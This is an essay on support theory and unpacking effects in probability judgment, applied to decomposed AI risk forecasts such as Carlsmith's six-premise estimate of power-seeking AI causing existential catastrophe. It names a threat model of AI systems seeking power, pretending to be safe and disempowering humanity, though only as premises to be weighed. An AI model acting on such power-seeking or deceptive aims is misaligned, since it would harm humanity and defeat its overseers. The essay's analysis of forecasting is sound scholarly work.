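# Support theory, unpacking effects and the reliability of decomposed AI risk estimates

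## How support theory explains judged probability

Support theory is a psychological account of how people judge probability. In *Support Theory*, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. The same event can therefore receive different probabilities when it is described differently, and a more detailed description usually receives a higher one. This matters for forecasts made by breaking an outcome into parts, as some well-known estimates of existential risk from AI were.

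In one experiment on causes of death in the United States, participants put the probability of death from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22%, and from "other natural causes" at 33%, for a total of 73%. Other participants, who were given no list, put the probability of death from "a natural cause" at 58%.

That gap violates probability theory. Every natural death is due to cancer, a heart attack or some other natural cause, and no death falls into two of these categories, so the probability of a natural death must equal the sum of the probabilities of the three. The wording should make no difference, because both wordings describe the same deaths. People's judgments are subadditive when the probability they give the whole is lower than the sum of the probabilities they give its parts.

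### The equation

In support theory, a hypothesis is a description of an event. "A natural cause" and "cancer, a heart attack or another natural cause" are different hypotheses, even though they describe the same event. The support for a hypothesis A, written s(A), is the strength of the evidence that the judge sees for it. Support can rest on data, such as a homicide rate, or on little more than an impression. For example, a judge may find more support for "Jim is an engineering major" the better the student's personality fits the stereotype of an engineer (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997, *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*).

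A judge weighs the hypothesis in question, the focal hypothesis, against an alternative hypothesis. When exactly one of the two must be true, the judged probability of A against B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Only the ratio counts. If A has three times the support of B, the judge puts A at 75%, whatever the units of support.

When B is the focal hypothesis instead, the equation gives P(B, A) = s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)). The denominator is the same as for P(A, B), so the two judgments add up to 1. This property is called binary complementarity. It holds for any wording of the two hypotheses, as long as the wording stays the same in both questions.

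So the equation alone does not produce the 73% and the 58%. For that, Tversky and Koehler needed an assumption about lists. "A natural cause" is an implicit disjunction, a general description that covers several possibilities without naming them. Written out as a list joined by "or", the same event becomes an explicit disjunction, and replacing the general description with the list is unpacking. If A is the general description and "B or C" is the list, with B and C mutually exclusive, the 1994 assumption was

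s(A) ≤ s(B or C) = s(B) + s(C)

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) uses memory and attention to explain why a general description has less support than the list. A list can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and give more weight to those they already had in mind. The paper compares the effect to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the map gets more detailed.

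### A worked case

Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses, A, B and C, is true, and that each has a support of 1. A judge who considers A weighs it against "not A", an implicit disjunction that covers B and C. Suppose "not A" has a support of only 1.5 in this packed form, though it would have 2 if it were spelled out as "B or C". The judge then gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4. The same arithmetic applies to B and C, so the three probabilities add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Binary complementarity still holds, because the judge gives "not A" a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, which adds up to 1 with the 0.4 for A.

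Support theory predicts that unpacking the focal hypothesis can raise its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative can lower it. When A is the focal hypothesis, rewriting the alternative, "not A", as "B or C" increases the alternative's support from 1.5 to 2, and the judged probability of A falls from 0.4 to one third. When "not A" is the focal hypothesis, the same rewriting raises its judged probability from 0.6 to two thirds.

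Koehler and colleagues describe the shortfall with a weight, w, which is the fraction of support that a packed alternative keeps from the combined support of its components. Here w is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. The judged probabilities of n equally supported hypotheses sum to n / (1 + w(n − 1)). With w at 0.75, the total would be about 1.29 for ten hypotheses and would approach a limit of about 1.33 as n grows.

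The weight need not be constant, though. Koehler and colleagues suggested that people spell out the alternatives less carefully when the focal hypothesis already looks strong, and they modelled this as w = 1 − b·s(A), where b is a positive constant. Setting b to 0.25 reproduces the worked case. If the support for all three hypotheses then doubles, their relative support stays the same, but the weight drops to 0.5 and the packed alternative has a support of 2. The judge therefore raises the probability of each hypothesis to 0.5, and the total rises from 1.2 to 1.5.

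To test this, they asked 115 Stanford students and staff to judge which social science a college student was majoring in, given one course the student had taken. The possible majors were economics, political science, psychology and sociology. The instructions stated that giving one major 35% meant giving the others 65%. Even so, 108 of the 115 participants gave totals above 100% across the four majors. Totals were higher for statistics and Western civilization, which a separate group had rated as closely related to all four subjects, than for French literature and modern physics.

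### Naming the parts and adding them up

The figures on natural deaths set one number for the whole against separate numbers for each part. Between these lies another way of asking: name all the parts in one question, and ask for a single number. Under the 1994 assumption the list in that question has exactly the support of its parts added together. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky gave up this equality in 1997 and replaced it with a weaker condition:

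s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate support theory with a man called Joe who may fly to Miami this year. Implicit subadditivity, the effect of naming the parts, means that "Joe will fly to Miami" has no more support than "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure". Explicit subadditivity means that the business-or-pleasure version has no more support than the sum of the support for the business trip and the support for the pleasure trip when a judge evaluates each separately.

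To see how the two combine, suppose the business trip and the pleasure trip have a support of 2 each, the list 3.5, the general description 3, and the alternative, that Joe stays away from Miami, 6. A judge would then give the general description a probability of 3/9, or 33%, and the list 3.5/9.5, or 37%. If the support of the parts added up, the list would get 4/10, or 40%.

The revision was needed because the old equality requires people to assess each item on the list at full strength and add the results, which is hard to do. Koehler and colleagues think that people instead form a summary impression of the whole hypothesis and evaluate that. Rottenstreich and Tversky offered two explanations, repacking and anchoring, for why the list receives less support than the sum of the support for each item.

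In repacking, the reader merges the list back into the general description. Someone who reads "a homicide by day or a homicide by night" may well think only of "a homicide", and then the list has hardly more support than the single word. "A homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" is probably harder to repack, since it brings two different kinds of crime to mind. With anchoring, the parts stay separate. The judge starts from a figure for one of them, say the business trip, and adjusts upward too little to account for the other. Either way, listing the parts inside one question should raise the answer by less than asking about each part separately. Judging how strongly unpacking has affected an estimate therefore requires knowing whether the forecaster answered one question containing a list or a separate question for each part.

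### Cars that will not start

The best-known demonstration is older than the theory. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort what could go wrong with a system into categories. Engineers use these fault trees to estimate how often complex systems fail, so it matters whether people notice when a branch is missing.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein give the design and the figures in their later chapter *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). College students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. They imagined 100 trips delayed by such a failure and divided them among the categories shown. One group saw six named categories plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named categories removed, so "all other problems" also had to cover the missing ones. All three groups read a warning that the named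 categories probably did not cover every possibility.

| Cause of failure | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
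| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

Based on the full tree, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8% in the first pruned tree and 61.1% in the second, but it reached only 14.0% and 22.7%. Most of the pruned causes' share went to the causes still listed. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failure as a whole less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

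Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, made the same mistake. Sixteen who saw the first pruned tree gave 21.5% to "all other problems", while the answers of thirteen who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into the catch-all category, compared with about 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. The groups were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree, though they still did not correct for it fully.

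### Physicians

Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 house officers (hospital doctors in training) at Stanford a short case about a 22-year-old woman. She had had pain in the lower right of her abdomen for 12 hours, and her last normal period was four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease.

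With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" 50% on average. With the long list, they gave 69% to "none of the above" and the three added diagnoses combined. That left less for the other diagnoses, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%, even though any doctor would already have known the three that were added.

Forgetting could explain that result, but it explains the next one poorly. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The average judgments were 14% for death during the admission, 26% for survival to discharge but death within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. The outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, so their probabilities should sum to 100%, but the averages sum to 164%,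 with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. Physicians would not forget that a patient might live for five years, so Redelmeier and colleagues attributed the result to attention. In their account, the question drew attention to one part of a continuum and left the rest with less.

Assuming that a single weight, w, applied to all four packed alternatives gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. The averages would then imply a w of about 0.41, meaning that the unnamed outcomes kept about two fifths of their support. Undoing the discount would turn the four judgments into roughly 6%, 13%, 33% and 48%. These figures are only indicative, because the calculation applies the equation to group averages and treats the weight as constant, which it probably is not. They agree in direction with the medical literature, since every group's average was higher than the published frequency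 of the outcome it judged.

### Is the question a hint?

A more ordinary explanation is that people may inflate the probability of whatever they are asked about, either because the question draws their attention to it or because they reason that nobody would ask about something far-fetched. This explanation and support theory predict different results when there are only two possibilities. If people inflate whichever possibility they are asked about, their judgments of the two should sum to more than 100%. Under support theory they should not, because each possibility is packed to the same degree in both questions.

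Redelmeier and colleagues ran that test on 149 medical students in Toronto, using the same heart attack patient. Half judged the probability that the man would survive the hospitalization, and their average was 78%. The other half judged the probability that he would die during it, and their average was 21%. The two averages sum to 99%, with a confidence interval from 94% to 104%. Brenner and Koehler likewise report that when people judge one specific hypothesis against another, the two judgments typically sum to 100%, though they cite some studies that found otherwise.

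Tversky and Koehler addressed the hint more directly by asking respondents to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children exactly matched the last digit of the respondent's own telephone number. A respondent whose number ended in 7 had little reason to think that the researchers had picked seven children deliberately. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Hints may well enlarge the effect in other experiments, as Redelmeier and colleagues acknowledge, but the effect also occurs without them.

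Unpacking also affects decisions, not just numerical estimates. In a final experiment, 148 Toronto medical students read one of two versions of a case about a 43-year-old woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. Both versions described the same symptoms. The short version said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The long version named sinusitis and four other, more serious conditions, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

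Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and suggest unpacking the alternative to a favoured diagnosis to curb overconfidence. This advice assumes that unpacking a possibility raises its judged probability. It usually does, but later experimenters found some lists that lowered it.

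## When unpacking has no effect, reverses or has another explanation

### Lists that lower the judgment

*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes an earlier experiment in which unpacking an event lowered its judged probability, the reverse of the usual effect. Students judged death from "a natural cause" more probable than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Neither the original version of support theory nor the 1997 version allows this.

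Their own experiment tested whether an example has to appear in the question to have this effect, or whether people only need to have it in mind. The participants were 162 first-year students in Durham, England, and Greensboro, North Carolina. One item described Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. Others got a version of the question that named a typical example of a pet a child might hate ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Two more groups spent a minute memorizing a list of words that included either the typical or the atypical example, then answered the general question.

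Across all the items, the average judgment was 56.2% for the general question, 57.3% when it named a typical example and 44.6% when it named an atypical one. Memorizing the examples made almost no difference, with averages of 55.1% and 55.0%. Atypical examples therefore lowered the average judgment only when they were part of the question. The drop of almost 12 points was statistically significant both across students and across items, though the analysis included only seven items.

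*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) also found that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered the judgment. People gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". To explain this, Sloman and colleagues proposed that people interpret a category narrowly. People asked about disease think of typical diseases, but if they are given a list, they think mostly of the items on it, which may replace examples with stronger support. On this view, a typical list changes little because people were already thinking of those examples, and an atypical list can raise the judgment if its items have strong support.

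The list may make readers think the question is about something else. The experimenters tried to rule this out by stating the alternative, as in "as opposed to loving all pets". That makes a misreading less likely, but people could still think mainly about horses.

The mix of examples also affects probability judgments. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". They had matched the cities for typicality and support. Over four experiments with 1,115 participants, people gave higher judgments overall to lists of diverse examples than to lists of similar ones. In the pilot experiment, the average judgment for descriptions without examples fell between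 the two.

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, propose a mechanism by which unpacking can either raise or lower probability judgments. They suggest that people think of possibilities one at a time, starting from the listed items, and that each possibility tends to resemble the last. Since people stop after a few, a search that starts among improbable possibilities may never get far from them. In their experiments, lists of typical items raised judgments and lists of atypical items lowered them within the same design.

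A list of strong examples can lower a judgment as well. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) found across six studies that extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details already came easily to mind. Their explanation is that a longer description is harder to process, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Splitting a probability into parts can have a similar effect. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024), participants who saw several probabilities for the parts of an outcome judged it less likely than participants who saw the total. The difference was large among people who did not mention the total when explaining their answers, and absent among those who did.

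### Pairs that sum to less than 100%

These findings count against the assumption about lists, but not against the support equation. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, 1999) challenged the equation itself. It identified conditions in which people's judgments are superadditive, meaning that the probabilities of the parts sum to less than the probability of the whole. Hadjichristidis and colleagues note that this happened even with only two parts that together covered every possibility. The result contradicts binary complementarity, which requires the two judgments to sum to 100%.

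Macchi and colleagues keep the idea that people judge probability by judging evidence, but argue that people may gather different evidence for different questions. Suppose one of two little-known towns must have more rain than the other. A judge who is asked about the first town finds little evidence that it is the rainier one, and assigns a support of 2 to that hypothesis and 3 to the alternative. When asked about the second town, the judge again finds little evidence that it is rainier, and assigns 2 to that hypothesis and 3 to the alternative. Each town gets a probability of 2/5, or 40%, for a total of 80%. The support equation allows this only if the support for a hypothesis depends on whether it is the focal hypothesis, whereas in the original theory each description has one support value.

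This seems to be an exception to the usual result, but it does mean that complementarity is a regularity with limits.

### Errors in recall

The probabilities people assign to separate parts may add up to too much even if unpacking has no effect. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow probability theory but make random errors when they consult their memories.

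In their model, a person remembers a number of episodes, each marked 1 if the event occurred in it and 0 if it did not. To estimate the event's probability, the person counts the 1s and divides by the number of episodes. The person misreads any given mark with probability d, whether it is a 1 or a 0. If the true proportion of 1s is p, the count includes the 1s that the person reads correctly, a share of p(1 − d), and the 0s that the person mistakes for 1s, a share of (1 − p)d. The average judgment is therefore

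p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

Suppose the event occurred in 20 of 100 episodes and d is 10%. On average, the person reads 18 of the 1s correctly and misreads 8 of the 0s as 1s, which gives an estimate of 26%. For an event that occurred in 80 of the 100 episodes, the same calculation gives 72 + 2, or 74%. Random errors therefore bias the average estimate toward 50%, because there are more 0s to misread when the event is rare and more 1s when it is common.

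Now take n hypotheses of which exactly one must be true. Their true probabilities sum to 1, so the average judgments sum to

(1 − 2d) × 1 + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

With two hypotheses, the errors cancel and the total is 1, which is binary complementarity. With three the total is 1 + d, and with five 1 + 3d, so the excess grows with the number of hypotheses. Similarly, the judgments of n parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the judgment of the whole, on average. An error rate of 7.5% would produce the 15-point gap in the experiment on natural deaths.

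Costello and Watts argue for their model on the grounds that one mechanism yields both results, while Tversky and Koehler had to add complementarity as a separate rule. This is not quite fair to Tversky and Koehler, because complementarity follows from the form of their support equation. Better evidence for the model comes from its prediction about the judged probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". In probability theory, the first two add up to the same total as the last two. Random errors distort all four judgments, but in the model the distortions cancel on average when the sum of the last two is subtracted from the sum of the first two. In two experiments the average difference was close to zero, as predicted, even though the individual judgments were biased.

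But the account has trouble with some of the other results. The physicians' total of 164% for the heart attack patient would require an error rate, d, of 32%. Under the formula, however, no average judgment can be lower than d, and the physicians' lowest was 14%. So d can be at most 14%, which limits the total to 128%, below the study's confidence interval. A single error rate therefore fits poorly, although chance may explain part of the mismatch because there were only about 13 physicians per outcome.

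A fixed error rate also cannot explain why totals rise with the strength of the evidence. They did so for the college majors and, Brenner and Koehler report, for five murder suspects when a case file implicated them more strongly. With five suspects, the formula gives a total of 1 + 3d however strong the evidence is.

The model's largest gap concerns lists within a single question. It predicts the same average judgment for "a natural cause" and a complete list of natural causes, because both pick out the same episodes. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) argues that recall errors can explain why separate judgments of the parts sum to too much, but not why naming the parts in one question raises or lowers the answer. To explain that effect, Zhu and colleagues use the idea that a list determines where people start searching.

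Zhu and colleagues also show that the same average judgments can arise without errors. People who can recall only a few cases would be unwise to take the proportions at face value. If someone has seen only one throw at a coconut, and it hit, adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss lowers the estimated chance of a hit from 1 to 2/3. This adjustment moves estimates toward 50%, just as misreading does, but on the whole it makes them more accurate. A later model, *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023), keeps the same pattern, in which the judged probabilities of two hypotheses add up to 100% and the total rises further above 100% as more hypotheses are added.

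### The number of options

Estimates may also move toward equal probabilities for all the options. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) called this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes how, as a consequence, people give an event a higher probability when the only alternative is that it does not happen than when the question splits that alternative into several cases.

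If a person would otherwise give an option the probability p, and puts a weight of λ on equal shares among n options, the judgment is (1 − λ)p + λ/n. With p at 10% and λ at 0.3, the judgment is 22% in a yes/no question and 14.5% when the question lists four options. For yes/no questions, this is the recall formula with d equal to λ/2. The two explanations therefore predict the same totals when people answer a separate yes/no question about each hypothesis, and only questions with more than two options can distinguish them.

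The Stanford doctors answered such questions, and their figures for gastroenteritis, 31% with three options and 16% with six, are close to the equal shares of 33% and 17%. Recall errors would not produce that drop, since they always move a judgment toward 50%. A preference for equal shares does not fully explain the fault tree results. A pruned tree had four options, so that preference could have lowered the figure for "all other problems" toward 25% but not below it. Both groups of students gave figures below 25%, which suggests that they also overlooked the missing causes.

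### A test on AI models

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, September 2026) tested whether the probabilities that AI models give show these patterns. The two systems tested were Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with downloadable weights. Qwen's probabilities came from the chances it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, and for some questions it also wrote out a probability.

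Li and colleagues used 160 classification problems, each with three possible labels. In 100 of them, the systems had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. Because exactly one label is correct, coherent answers must average one third for the first question and two thirds for each of the other two.

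| Question | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 33.3% | 38.0% | 23.8% | 34.2% |
| Is the label not X? | 66.7% | 67.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 66.7% | 62.4% | 43.5% | not asked |

Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 problems. Qwen's first-word probabilities summed to only 0.71. Neither system showed the unpacking effect, since both gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", by 5 points for Jev and 6 for Qwen.

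Jev's figures partly fit the recall formula. A total of 1.14 for three labels implies a d of 14%, and the formula then predicts 62% for both "Y or Z" and "not X". Jev gave almost exactly that for "Y or Z", but 67.4% for "not X". So Jev's answers to two of the three questions look like estimates that have moved toward 50%, while the word "not" has an effect that the formula does not cover.

Qwen's low total reflects how Li and colleagues obtained the probabilities more than any general tendency of language models. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities for the three labels, they summed to about 1.03. Written probabilities are closer to what someone gets by asking a chatbot for a forecast, but Li and colleagues did not test unpacking with them.

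Another reason the test is a weak guide to AI forecasts is that every question repeated the definitions of all three labels, so "Y or Z" could not remind a system of anything that "not X" left out. An open-ended future event has many more possibilities to overlook, so an unpacking effect could still appear in forecasts about one. The excess in Jev's totals is more useful in practice, because it means that anyone who asks about several exclusive outcomes one at a time should check whether the answers sum to 1 before using them. It is unclear how far this extends to other models. Li and colleagues ran Qwen with its reasoning switched off, and they cite a study in which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, satisfied binary complementarity almost perfectly.

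## What the theory predicts for a chain of stages

Forecasters add the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. Some forecasts of AI catastrophe instead list stages that must all happen, so forecasters multiply the probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A well-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help them. Carlsmith gave six premises about what would happen by 2070 and judged how likely each was, assuming the earlier ones were true.

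| Premise | Probability | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 35.0% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13.0% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31.2% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
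| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 8.1% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. The last column, calculated from them, gives the chance that each premise fails after all the earlier ones hold. Its entries add up to the remaining 94.9%.

These numbers are one person's estimates from 2021. Carlsmith wrote at the time that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

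Carlsmith also listed ways that multiplying the premises' probabilities could mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. They may avoid very high probabilities, so that every added premise lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, and he would have added a percentage point or two to account for this. But he warned that a short argument, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen.

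### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith was answering an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made in 2016 about an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which comes to about 2% overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, compared with 25% from Silver's estimates for the two remaining stages.

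Yudkowsky named the pattern the multiple-stage fallacy and traced it to three errors. Forecasters judge a late stage by what they believe today instead of what they would believe if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make any outcome look unlikely.

Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported. But one nomination cannot show that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later wiki version of the objection, argues more narrowly that Silver misjudged the last two stages, given that Trump had passed the first four. Replacing Silver's estimates for those two stages with the market's 74% raises the total from 1.6% to 4.6%. The comparison is rough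 because the traders also knew how the votes had gone and who was still in the race.

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said, and that he saw only one plausible route to revival. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. He still defended the method, noting that businesses use it to estimate how many visitors will get through each step to a purchase. That example supports multiplying the probabilities more than it supports estimating them by judgment, since a business can often measure the rate at each step.

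The arithmetic is not in doubt. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer for any number of stages, provided the probabilities are right and every route to the outcome passes through the stages. Any fallacy must therefore come from the probabilities or the choice of stages.

### How well people condition

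Experiments on conditional probability give partial evidence of the first error Yudkowsky describes. In *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) briefly showed 45 Princeton students sets of 20 coloured shapes. In separate trials, the students estimated the share of shapes that were red, for example, the share that were red squares, and the probability that a shape was square assuming it was red. The true conditional probability was 33%, 67% or 89%, depending on the type of set. The students' average estimates were 35%, 63% and 82%, so they understood the question well.

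Their answers also allow a small test of multiplying stage estimates, because the students judged "red square" directly as well. The two-stage estimate for "red square" is the average for "red" multiplied by the average for "square, assuming red".

| Type of set | True share with both features | Direct estimate | Multiplied estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 19% | 11% |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 37% |
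| High | 80% | 80% | 71% |

The multiplied estimate was closer to the truth for the low and medium sets, and the direct estimate for the high ones.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked 557 people online about 12 pairs of future events, such as humans walking on Mars by 2050 and NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030. Direct estimates that both events would happen averaged 43%, while multiplying the averages for each pair gives 21%. Nobody knows yet which is nearer the truth, but the results with shapes suggest that a multiplied estimate can be much lower than a direct one because the direct one is too high.

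Neither task required anyone to imagine a surprise. An experiment in *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) came closer to requiring this, using the 1992 presidential election. Twenty students learned from a results website whether Bill Clinton had won or lost one swing state, then judged the probability of the same result in a second state. Another twenty only supposed the first result, and a third twenty heard nothing about a first state. The average judgments were 64% after learning, 53% after supposing and 51% with no first state. Clinton's results matched in 60% of the pairs, so the students who supposed the first result took too little account of it.

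A shortfall of that size would compound over a long chain. If a forecaster judged five later stages to be 53% likely each when the right figure was 64%, the product would be only 39% of the correct value. But supposing a fact does not always lower the answer. In two card-deck experiments from the same paper, students who supposed a fact gave nearly the same average answer as those who learned it, though they were less accurate.

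The direction of the error also depends on how the stages are related. Updating too little makes the product too low when passing one stage makes the next more likely, as with a candidate who keeps winning, and too high when it makes the next less likely. Carlsmith's fourth premise could make the next stage more or less likely, because a trillion dollars of damage would be evidence that AI systems can do great harm but might also frighten governments into stopping them.

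### From "and" to "or"

Before settling on "multiple-stage fallacy", Yudkowsky had worried about an "unpacking fallacy", which sounds like something support theory already covers. In a 2013 forum exchange, a participant who had searched the literature pointed out that the original experiments involved possibilities joined by "or". Any one of the listed natural causes is enough for a natural death, but a chain of stages is joined by "and", so every stage must occur.

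If anything, the theory suggests that more detail would make a chain seem more likely. Zhao, Shah and Osherson note that a description combining two events may bring more evidence to mind than a description of one, which would help explain why their participants gave such high probabilities to both events happening.

Support theory does apply to the hypothesis that no catastrophe happens. A catastrophe that needs six stages fails to happen if the first stage fails, or if the first holds and the second fails, and so on. These six possibilities are mutually exclusive and together make up "no catastrophe". A forecaster who lists the stages has therefore also unpacked "no catastrophe", as the last column of the table of Carlsmith's premises shows.

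Suppose a judge assigns a support of 1 to catastrophe and 4 to "no catastrophe". The direct estimate of catastrophe is then 1/5, or 20%. If reading the list of ways the chain could break raises the support for "no catastrophe" to 7 and leaves the support for catastrophe at 1, the estimate falls to 1/8, or 12.5%. If the added detail also raises the support for catastrophe, to 1.75, the estimate stays at 20%. The list could even raise the estimate if the judge finds those ways far-fetched, because listing atypical examples of an outcome tends to lower its judged probability.

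All of these are direct estimates by someone who has read the list. To get a multiplied estimate, the forecaster answers six yes/no questions, one about whether each stage happens. Support theory requires the probabilities that a stage happens and that it fails to add up to 100%, but this doesn't determine whether an answer of 65% should have been 75%. Predicting a bias in the product requires another assumption about how people answer yes/no questions.

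### Which way the product moves

One candidate is Costello and Watts's model of recall errors. With an error rate, d, of 0.1, a stage whose true probability is 90% gets an average judgment of 82%. For six such stages, the product of these judgments is 30% instead of the true 53%, much as Yudkowsky feared. But the same errors raise judgments of stages whose true probability is below 50%. Three stages at 20% each have a true product of 0.8%. The average judgment for each is 26%, so the product more than doubles, to 1.8%.

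Some of Carlsmith's stage probabilities are above 50% and others are below it, so the errors largely cancel. Under the model, no average judgment can exceed 1 − d, so his 95% for the last premise means d is at most 5%. Correcting for a d of 5% would change his estimates to about 67%, 83%, 39%, 67%, 39% and 100%, and raise their product from 5.1% to 5.6%. This is only a rough check, because the model describes averages over many judgments and these come from one person, but it gives little reason to think that a mechanical drift toward 50% produced the low total.

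In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a stronger kind of drift. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each of n stages about 50%, whatever the facts, so the total ends up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares thought the later probabilities should instead become extreme, because a world that has already passed several stages probably has some common cause pushing it through all of them.

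In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which allows a partial check. If the number of stages determined the total, the shorter chain should have given a much higher one, but it gave 4.6%. This is weak evidence, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent and said he was used to thinking in six premises.

Unpacking can also change the estimate for a single stage. Carlsmith's third premise says that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. A list of reasons to expect this, such as systems that pretend to be safe or companies that cut corners to keep up with competitors, might raise his estimate from 40% to 50%. The total would then rise by the same proportion, from 5.1% to 6.4%. A list of reasons why the problem might turn out to be easy could instead lower his estimate. The effect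 on the product therefore depends on which side of each yes/no question is unpacked, and can't be predicted from the number of stages alone.

### Listing routes to catastrophe

Some models of AI risk join their parts with "or". *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model with Soares's 2022 model, in which any of several conditions can lead to catastrophe. The findings on subadditivity apply directly to disjunctive models and suggest that their estimates are too high.

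Suppose there are five mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a true probability of 2%, for a total of 10%. With d at 0.1, a forecaster who judges each route separately gives each one 11.6% on average, and the five add up to 58%. Asked one question about catastrophe by any route, the same forecaster would say 18%. Someone who wants to push the estimate up can therefore list more routes, or list more stages to push it down.

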